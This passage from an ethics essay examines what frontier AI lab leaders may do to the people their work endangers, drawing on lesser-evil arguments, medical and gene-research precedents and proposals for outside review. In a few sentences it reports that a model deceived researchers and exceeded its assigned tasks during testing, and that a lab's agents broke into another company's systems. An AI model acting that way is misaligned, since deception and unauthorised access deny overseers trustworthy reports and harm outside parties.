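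If Karnofsky is right, a leader can't fairly be blamed for wrecking an agreement that was never on offer, and withdrawing alone would achieve little. But the tiger comparison leaves out the bystanders. A person who shoots at an attacking tiger in a crowded campsite has to consider the other campers, and a lab that builds dangerous AI to stay ahead of careless rivals endangers people who aren't racing.

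If Karnofsky is right, it is also less certain that other developers will copy a careful lab's precautions, since those who don't care about danger have little reason to adopt expensive ones. He expects them to adopt cheap ones, and he hopes that responsible companies will put pressure on the rest by attracting better staff. He concedes that Anthropic's departure would slow progress somewhat, and that he would welcome slower progress if nothing else changed. His case therefore depends on the judgement that Anthropic's safety work is worth more than the harm it does by speeding up progress. He has a large financial stake in that judgement because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, as the episode's summary acknowledges.

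The statements of September 2026 are some evidence against Karnofsky's picture, at least for the companies whose leaders made them. He could answer that agreeing with a rival's essay requires no sacrifice and that no Chinese developer was among them. A delay at Anthropic is better evidence. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If Anthropic keeps its place in the race despite the delay, it will be harder to argue that a lab can never wait without falling behind.

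### What an emergency permits, and for how long

A lesser-evil argument justifies only what is needed to avoid the greater evil. A man who breaks into a closed pharmacy to get insulin for a dying stranger may take the insulin, but not the money in the till. Similarly, if a lab's existence lowers the total risk from 20% to 18%, that may justify running the lab, but not skipping a test it could have run without losing its good influence.

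The same limit applies to the earlier example of a release that would cause 90 more expected deaths now than after two months' more work. Suppose that the rival, a month behind, is preparing a far more dangerous model, with 1,000 expected deaths. Going first prevents none of those deaths if the rival releases its model anyway. The leader could defend the early release as the lesser evil only if it reduced the chance of the rival's release by at least nine percentage points, enough to offset the 90 additional expected deaths. In a market where companies answer each other's releases with their own, an early release might well make the rival's more likely.

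The argument also stops applying when the facts change. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer thought that Britain's decision to bomb German cities in the Second World War might have been defensible while Britain stood alone and had no other way to resist a Nazi victory. But that emergency had passed long before the bombing reached its height, and most of the civilian deaths came after the emergency was over. By then, Britain had built the bombers, trained the crews and organised much of its war effort around using them.

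Frontier labs have built up similar momentum. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of this is committed years ahead. The lab's effect on the total risk could change much sooner, for example if its rivals became more careful or an international agreement came within reach. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment, but the lesser-evil argument could stop applying much earlier. If a lab's presence began to raise the total risk, the argument would no longer justify carrying on as before, even if somebody could build AI safely.

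### Dirty hands

Walzer's "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973) suggests that the leader may still have wronged somebody even if the numbers are favourable, the leader has sought an agreement and the lab takes no unnecessary risks. Walzer imagines a politician whose police have captured a rebel leader. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within a day. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the residents. Walzer thinks a good politician might have to give this order and would still be guilty of a wrong. He would trust the politician more for feeling guilty, since someone who felt nothing would find it easier to order torture the next time.

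On this view, a leader could be right to run a frontier lab and still wrong the people it endangers. A successful lesser-evil argument would then not establish a role permission, which is supposed to mean that the act wrongs nobody. The comparison is also too favorable to the leader in one respect, because Walzer's politician won an election and acts in the name of the people in the apartment buildings, whereas a lab leader has taken on the job of rescuing people who did not ask to be rescued.

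Many philosophers find it incoherent to call an act both the right thing to do and a wrong. If it was right, they say, the politician should feel regret but not guilt. But even those who reject Walzer's paradox can accept that someone who acts justifiably may still owe something to the people harmed. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm developed. The crew finished unloading and kept the ship tied to the dock, where the waves threw it against the structure and did $500 worth of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court found that the crew had acted prudently, since casting off would have been reckless. It still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

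A lab can meet some of its obligations in this way. For example, OpenAI can compensate Hugging Face for the break-in, whatever its reasons for running the tests. But a lab can't compensate the dead after a catastrophe, so a leader who relies on the lesser-evil argument has to meet most of their obligations beforehand. At the least, they should tell people how much danger the lab believes it is imposing, spend what they reasonably can to reduce it, and support rules that would let every lab slow down together. Walzer worried that usually nobody punishes politicians who dirty their hands for the public good, and a lab leader who does the same may also become extremely rich.

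## Which permissions the role could carry today

A lab leader who has no permission to gamble with outsiders' lives might still have lesser permissions. How much support each permission needs depends on whom it burdens. If it burdens only people who chose to deal with the company as staff, investors or customers, the terms they accepted may be enough, provided those terms are settled and public. If it burdens outsiders, who accepted no terms, it also needs public endorsement and reflective acceptability.

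### Favouring the company

Like any other executive, a lab leader may use all the company's spare chips for its next model rather than give any to a university team working on malaria. Investors could complain only if the leader spent their money on something they had never agreed to fund. This permission depends only on a settled institution, and company law is settled enough to support it.

The most serious challenge comes from Peter Singer, who argues in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A company with that many chips could prevent a great deal of harm. But Singer's principle applies to everyone with resources to spare, so if he is right, the rich recluse has no such freedom either.

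The permission lets a leader choose among good uses of the company's resources, but it doesn't let them neglect precautions against harming people. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons instead of giving to charity, but not by putting off the repair of his car's brakes. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe enough. A leader who moved computing power from safety tests to a product launch to please investors would be neglecting a precaution, as the father would if he put off the brake repair.

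### Ordinary product risks

Chatbots invent court cases, and coding agents sometimes delete the wrong files. Users who know this can accept the risk, but a patient whose clinic uses a model to summarise medical notes may never have heard of the lab. The long-established law of negligence still protects that patient, because it covers bystanders as well as buyers. Legislatures and courts have shaped this law in public, and most people accept on reflection that companies may sell ladders and medicines under it. All three conditions are roughly met, provided the lab takes reasonable care, admits the faults it knows about and pays for the damage it causes.

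Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, compares the AI rules and guidance of the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that all divide responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. In the EU, for example, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation using it must arrange the oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Wang thinks this division makes sense because a bank or hospital knows things a lab can't, such as which outside firms may receive a confidential file.

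A critic could reply that the arrangement leaves users answerable for machines they don't control. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives were in that position. The number of users also matters. If a product seriously harms one in a million of its billion weekly users each week, that is 1,000 people a week. The permission still holds at that scale, but the standard of reasonable care is higher, because a safeguard too expensive for a firm with 500 customers may cost a lab a fraction of a cent per user.

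### Withholding a model that customers want

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, while Gangwar calls it a cancellation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

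Customers had no claim to a product that OpenAI hadn't yet sold them. Investors lost whatever the model would have earned that autumn. Unless the danger was immediate, an engineer who wiped the model's files to prevent the launch would have wronged OpenAI and its investors by destroying something very valuable without authority. Altman could stop the same launch without wronging them, because deciding what to sell is part of his job. So this is a true role permission, and probably the clearest one that lab leaders have. It is also easy to justify, since the people who bear the cost chose to invest in a company whose leaders make such decisions.

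But withholding a model can also lead to deaths. Suppose the shelved model would have caught enough missed diagnoses to save 500 people a month. A two-month delay would then lead to 1,000 deaths, far more than the 90 it prevented in the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand risk. A leader who cared only about the total number of lives saved would release the model. Those patients have as much at stake as anyone, and a leader who let them die to keep prices high would deserve contempt. Still, people don't usually have a right to a treatment that nobody has offered them yet, so the leader could behave very badly without violating their rights.

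A lab leader has less freedom to switch off a system that people already depend on. A dialysis company may close a clinic, but it has to give the patients time to find another. Similarly, if a hospital has rebuilt its emergency department around a model, the lab has to take that dependence into account before shutting the model down. A grave enough danger could justify cutting off access overnight, but the leader would still owe the hospital a warning and whatever help the lab could give.

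### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defense department in July 2025. The two sides later fell out over how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to be able to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

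In February 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported that military officials were threatening to use a Cold War-era law to force Anthropic to comply. Amodei still refused, saying mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values" and AI was not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control. President Trump then announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk.

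Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found that the department had enough grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

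These rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, not whether the refusal wronged anyone. A private person may generally decline to sell to an army. Anthropic said its contracts had never included the two disputed uses. If so, it broke no promise by refusing them. The recluse could have refused on the same grounds. The role matters only because Amodei was risking investors' money, which he could do under the same authority that let Altman shelve a model.

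The department has a serious objection, which is that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself. Anthropic largely agrees. It has said that no private company should take part in "operational decision-making", and describes its two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas" instead. That distinction is hard to maintain. If the only way to stop a swarm of drones were a weapon that fired faster than a person could approve each shot, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would decide the outcome of the battle. The objection also grows stronger when the government has fewer alternatives. The department signed similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, so it could turn to another supplier. If all four companies had refused together, they would have been making defence policy.

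The permission therefore covers openly and lawfully declining to sell. A leader who defied a valid legal order would need the kind of justification any citizen needs for civil disobedience. A leader who agreed to the department's terms and then secretly sabotaged the model would be deceiving soldiers who might rely on it in combat.

What the government is asking for also matters. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, one approved customer at a time, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A leader who refused would be exposing people to a danger that their own government wanted to reduce. Amodei's reasons for refusing the Pentagon would not help justify that refusal.

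### Keeping dangerous findings secret

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. But in a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

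Secrecy might wrong the people who rely on the weak encryption, including a dissident whose messages a hostile state is already storing in the hope of reading them later. But publishing the attack would endanger the same people sooner. They need a warning that doesn't teach anyone how to attack them, and they have roughly that. On 2 December the government told everyone to hurry to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the labs have supported the call. The labs expect to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

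Similarly, security researchers have long reported flaws privately to whoever can fix them, then published them after allowing time for a repair. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days. Anyone who finds a flaw can follow this practice, so a lab leader who does so needs no special permission.

The labs departed from the usual practice in ways that outsiders could object to. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and their statement mentions no other government. One of the agencies involved, the National Security Agency (NSA), protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. A hospital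 in Brazil, for instance, has to trust all of them. The labs also set no date for publishing their methods, and without the dates of discovery, outsiders can't tell how long the labs waited before warning the public.

Even the warning was hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief notes that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A danger can be significant without being immediate, but a company deciding whether to replace its encryption this month or next year needs to know which systems are at risk. Bitcoin owners can't tell from the labs' statement whether the flaws affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

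The labs could answer that naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look. That is a good reason for silence now, but it weakens with time. The labs themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If adversaries are likely to find the flaws anyway, secrecy only delays them, and it should last no longer than people need to protect themselves. A leader may therefore keep a method secret for a while, but may not hide the danger itself, and has even less excuse for hiding it to protect sales.

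### Misleading people about the danger

Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in Russell's article, first appears on a television talk show beside a teenager with lung cancer. He tells the hostile audience that his employers would hardly want to sell a product that causes cancer, since it would kill their customers. The trick works because his reply sounds like an answer. A lab leader who used the same trick about AI would wrong the voters, legislators and employees who might have acted differently if they had known how dangerous the lab believed AI to be.

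No settled institution allows the leader of an AI lab to mislead the public by understating a danger. Public endorsement couldn't make this permissible, because people who have been misled about a danger haven't agreed to it. The same is true of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would hurt competitors.

The best defence of lying is that the truth can sometimes start a panic. In the summer of 1949 Stafford Cripps, Britain's finance minister, repeatedly denied that he would devalue the pound, and that September he cut its value against the dollar by about 30%. An honest answer would have set off a rush to sell the currency, and many people think he had little choice but to lie. A leader whose lab had found a way through banks' encryption might feel just as trapped if a journalist asked about it. But the leader could routinely decline to comment on unpublished security research, which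 would keep the secret without a lie. Cripps also had to defend himself in Parliament, where Winston Churchill attacked him for the denials. Fear of panic is no reason to lie to a regulator, who can hear the truth in private.

Outsiders depend heavily on what the labs choose to tell them. Wang reports that AI developers' average score on an index of how much they disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Independent assessors may make false statements riskier for a leader. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for discussions with employees, who might tell an assessor that a reassuring claim is untrue.

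### Exposing outsiders to catastrophe

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company still planned to release the model broadly, with stronger safeguards, and to limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

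OpenAI would need no special permission if those safeguards made the model about as safe as an ordinary product, but that is difficult to show. Safety cases are structured arguments from evidence about risk, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Altman has warned that companies do not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

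A leader who can't show that the risk is small needs permission to impose one that may be large. None of the three conditions supports such permission today. There is no settled rule for how much risk is too much, nobody entitled to speak for the world's outsiders has accepted the risk, and many outsiders, especially the young, could reasonably refuse it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to establish such governance quickly, which would hardly be urgent if the company's leaders already had the public's authority to decide. A lesser-evil argument might still justify imposing the risk, but that justification wouldn't come from the leader's role.

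### Holding back and putting people at risk

The permissions to restrain a model are easier to justify than the permission to expose people to one, most likely because people have strong rights against others endangering them and few rights to a new product. Amodei draws a related distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling voluntary safety measures by companies "a no-brainer" but showing more caution about government action because it can "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks". His worry applies at least as well to a lab that goes ahead, since it imposes its judgement on unwilling people who do believe in the risks. Those people may lose their lives, whereas an over-regulated company loses money.

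People who see no moral difference between harming someone and failing to save them will find the contrast less convincing. They might still prefer caution because a lab can release a model next month but can't undo a catastrophe. But a patient who dies during that month of waiting can't be brought back either, so irreversibility supports delay only if the possible catastrophe is bad enough, or likely enough, to outweigh such deaths.

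Withholding a model can also concentrate power. A lab that keeps its best system from the public may still use it to write code, make discoveries and build the next system, while everybody else works with something weaker. Amodei lists a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use powerful AI to dominate the world. Limiting Astra's strongest capabilities to trusted testers may protect people from hackers, but it also lets OpenAI choose who gets them. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't necessarily protect outsiders either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

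Permission to withhold a model from customers doesn't entitle a lab's leader to reserve it for the company's own use, just as a pharmacist who may refuse to sell a dangerous drug isn't thereby entitled to take it home. The more a lab uses a withheld model itself, the more its leader has to explain to outsiders.

Wang proposes a division of authority that would limit this problem. A lab may deserve "an emergency veto on catastrophic model deployment", because it can often see a dangerous capability before anyone else. But that doesn't entitle it to control what its customers do. The organisation that takes an action with AI should normally have the final say over it, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. Wang acknowledges a possible bias, having worked on a system that controls AI actions this way.

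The veto is easier to defend than another of Wang's suggestions, that the lab or another "upstream authority" should by default decide whether to release a dangerous capability at all. Seeing a danger early qualifies someone to raise the alarm, but it doesn't entitle them to accept the danger on other people's behalf. A ship's lookout who spots an iceberg should be able to stop the engines, but not to decide that the passengers will risk a collision. Wang's first criterion is that authority should go to those who bear the consequences. In a catastrophe, most of those people would be outside the lab, so the criterion counts against letting the lab's leader approve the risk alone.

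### What knowledge and control require

In 1969 a patient at the University of California, Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position has a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking a confidence.

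Tarasoff was an outsider to the therapy, but the therapist's role created a duty towards her whether or not she endorsed it. Roles add obligations more readily than permissions, mainly because a new obligation burdens the person who took the job, while a permission to endanger outsiders burdens people who agreed to nothing. Lab leaders know about dangerous capabilities months before the public does, and they can stop a training run when nobody else can. That gives them strong duties to investigate warnings, tell the people at risk and stop when the danger is too great. Tarasoff's case also suggests that informing the authorities may not be enough if they do too little.

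Duties to protect come with limits on the means, so a leader can't cite a duty to protect humanity as permission to do whatever protecting it takes. A bodyguard has to protect the client and may take a bullet to do it, but may not pull a passer-by into the line of fire.

The table gives the result for each permission under the conditions of December 2026.

| Claimed permission | Who could be wronged | Conditions needed | Result today | Main objection |
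|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the company's mission or investors | Investors, if the leader ignores agreed terms | Settled institution | Yes, but not by cutting precautions | The resources could save many lives elsewhere |
| Impose ordinary product risks | Users and bystanders | All three | Yes, with care, honesty and compensation | Users answer for systems they don't control |
| Withhold or halt a model | Investors; people who already depend on it | Settled institution | Yes, with notice where people depend on it | Delay can cost lives and concentrate power |
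| Refuse a government's demands | Investors; citizens who need the system for their defence | Settled institution for a lawful refusal to sell | Yes for open, lawful refusals; not for refusing to reduce a danger to outsiders | Elected governments should decide on defence |
| Keep dangerous findings secret | People who rely on the flawed systems | All three, if secrecy leaves outsiders exposed | Methods only, and for a limited time | Two companies and one government control the knowledge |
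| Mislead the public or regulators about risk | Everyone who relies on the claim | All three | No | The truth could cause panic |
| Expose outsiders to catastrophe | Nearly everyone | All three | No | Stopping might leave the world in greater danger |

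## How earlier new roles gained permissions, and what lab leadership would need

The lab leader's lack of permission to expose outsiders to catastrophe may be temporary. Surgery and flying airliners were once new roles too, and both now carry special permissions. Doctors who experiment on people and biologists who splice genes at first decided for themselves how much danger to impose on others, and both now have public permission to impose some.

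### Experiments on people

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 people, most of them doctors, of crimes that included lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment set out ten principles for research, which became known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The code allows experiments kept within "reasonably well-defined bounds" and makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It also rules out experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable someone, except perhaps those in which the researchers are subjects too. That exception may appeal to lab leaders, who would die along with everyone else in an extinction, but they would still need the other subjects' consent.

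Nobody enforced the Code in the United States, where many researchers assumed it was meant for Nazis. According to *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research*, Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 unethical studies by respected investigators in 1966. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would be getting "some cells". Beecher had also reviewed 100 consecutive papers published in a leading journal in 1964 and found serious ethical problems in 12, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*.

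In 1932, the US Public Health Service began observing untreated syphilis in about 400 poor Black men in Alabama. The study was supposed to last six months, and the men received free meals and burial insurance, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*. Nobody told them they had syphilis, and the researchers withheld penicillin even after it became available. The study ended only in 1972, after the journalist Jean Heller exposed it. Homedes and Ugalde (2025), in *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?*, trace outside review to 1953, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring a panel to approve its in-house clinical research. The Public Health Service extended the requirement in 1966, yet its own syphilis study continued for six more years.

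Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a commission to draft ethical standards. According to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, its members included experts in religion, law and industry as well as medicine. The Act also made ethics boards a condition of federal funding. Later regulations require each board to have at least one member from outside the institution. The head of a hospital can block a study the board has approved, but can't approve one it has rejected. No frontier lab has given outsiders that kind of veto over its chief executive.

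A doctor has to choose the treatment that seems best for each patient, but an approved researcher may let chance decide who gets a new drug and who gets a placebo, partly for the benefit of future patients. The subjects still have to agree. In the 1975 Declaration of Helsinki, which *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* quotes, the World Medical Association added that "the interest of science and society should never take precedence" over subjects' well-being. A researcher therefore can't justify harming a subject on the grounds that the results might save thousands of patients.

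Since 1996, American rules have let researchers test emergency treatments on patients who are unconscious and so can't consent, if existing treatments are unsatisfactory and the patients stand to benefit. The researchers must first consult the local community and publicise the study. When a company tested a blood substitute on trauma victims in the 2000s, residents who objected could opt out by wearing a bracelet, but nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe that way.

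Institutions can also lose their permission. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died after inhaling a chemical the researchers gave her. Federal officials then suspended almost all federally funded research on people at the university.

### Gene splicing and the people next door

Most people outside an AI lab are more like the neighbours of a laboratory than the subjects of a clinical trial. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked biologists everywhere not to do the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from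 different organisms. As far as anyone knows, all biologists complied.

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines let biologists splice genes in suitably secure laboratories but banned some experiments, such as copying the genes for botulinum toxin into bacteria or deliberately releasing modified organisms into the environment.

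Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are open to the same complaint. The public had more of a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a high-security laboratory. The city council held hearings in the summer of 1976, called for a local moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 100 hours of work, the board recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the NIH's, and the council made those conditions law in February 1977.

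A resident who still disliked the research could no longer object that the people at risk hadn't been consulted. Harvard's biologists now had something close to a role permission to expose unwilling neighbours to a slight risk. But the board had concluded that the remaining danger was small, and it could speak only for Cambridge, while a harmful microbe that escaped could have spread to Boston.

In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a recombinant-DNA treatment on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost research grants and had to give up the leadership of his division. The NIH could punish him even though he had treated the patients abroad, because he depended on American money. A privately funded company that had moved abroad would have had less to fear.

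### Igniting the atmosphere

The directors of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a far worse possibility and assessed the risk themselves. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would burn the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran part of the project. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon found flaws in Teller's assumptions, and later calculations indicated that any such reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. The project went ahead, and the first test, on 16 July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

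The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had told her in an interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculations had come out slightly lower. Historians have good reason to doubt the figure. Buck reported it 17 years after the event, and no known wartime calculation contains it. The physicists were comparing the energy the reaction would produce with the energy it would lose, which doesn't yield such odds. Bethe later insisted that ignition had never been a matter of probability because it was impossible. Compton may just have meant "practically never" by "three in a million".

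If Compton did set such a limit, he was willing to accept up to a three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people then alive, or about 7,000 expected deaths. Congress never considered whether that risk was acceptable, since most members had voted to fund the project without knowing what it was for. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade is more than 30,000 times as high as Compton's limit, although it covers the whole industry rather than a single test.

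Germany had surrendered two months before the test, which weakens the defense that the directors were racing the Nazis and that any public consultation would have told the enemy about the bomb. They got the physics right, but that didn't entitle them to decide for everyone. American bomb designers also made serious mistakes. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A comparable mistake about the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

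### What the regulated roles have in common

Medical researchers and gene splicers gained their permissions in similar ways. Someone outside each project reviewed it before it began and could reject it. The people exposed to the risks either consented or had someone to represent them. Researchers who broke the rules could lose the right to continue.

Both fields also reduced the danger before anyone authorised the remaining risk. Ethics boards turned down reckless trials, and biologists switched to weaker bacteria. Neither case is a precedent for the public knowingly accepting a substantial chance of catastrophe. Lab leaders who followed the same process could hope for permission to impose the small risk that remained after good safeguards, but they should expect a refusal if the risk stayed large.

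Outside review can also do harm. In the 2000s, intensive-care units in Michigan sharply reduced deadly infections by having doctors follow a five-item checklist. In 2007 a federal office objected that the hospitals had carried out research on people without proper ethical approval, and the researchers stopped collecting data. Officials relented within months, but a regulator could make a similar mistake with a useful medical AI. This is a good argument for matching the review to the danger, but it has little force against reviewing systems that their own makers think might kill everyone.

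### Testing models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

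The proposal would provide outside review and the power to refuse. If Congress enacted it, Americans would also have authorised it through their representatives. By September, the Senate was discussing a similar idea. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, though their draft would also override state AI laws. Federal testing is still voluntary, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the testing centre's budget at $15 million.

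Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework in the same month, and some of its options are weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Each lab would hire its own evaluator. Anthropic admits that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. Under another option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a risk, but only after a listed failure, such as a missing report or a finding of significant danger by the lab or its evaluator. Even the FAA has relied too heavily on the companies it regulates. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and that two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

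The comparison with aircraft also fails because a model can do damage during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, whereas an airliner is harmless until it moves. Anthropic's framework would require labs to report on risky models they use internally, but none of its listed remedies would allow the agency to stop a training run.

Aviation regulators also set a numerical standard, under which a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Amodei asks for "high standards of safety" and Anthropic refers to "significant risk", but neither gives a number, so somebody would still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe is too much. Amodei accepts that tougher rules may be necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. Given his own estimate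 that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the nuclear comparison may already be the better one.

### A citizens' assembly for the world

Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose involving the people AI endangers through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. They treat the race between countries, like the one between labs, as an assurance game, and they doubt that evaluators engaged by the labs and using the labs' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government.

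A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a way to start quickly. Vast numbers of people would tell AI models what AI should do and should never do, and the models would produce a draft within months. Participants in live online discussions would then revise it. Finally, national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify or replace the draft. Meta tried something like the second stage in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality.

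An assembly of this kind could represent a farmer in Bangladesh, whom an American agency does not represent. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and later judge whether they had acted legitimately. It might also set the highest risk of catastrophe that a regulator may approve.

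But Landemore expects the resulting document to have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which, as she acknowledges, many signatories violate daily. The assembly could therefore say no, but it couldn't stop anyone from going ahead. In Cambridge, an elected council turned the review board's advice into law. The United Nations, which Landemore would like to convene the global assembly, has no comparable power over AI companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, describes two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, but they are meant to assess evidence and help countries agree.

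The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection to such assemblies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). People who study a question for weeks often change their minds, so their conclusions may no longer match those of the public they were chosen to represent, which then has to defer to strangers. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion. The ban ended only after the whole electorate voted in 2018, and nobody has ever held a worldwide referendum. Another weakness of the quick first stage is that the labs would use their own models to run a consultation about their own powers.

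### Someone who can stop the lab

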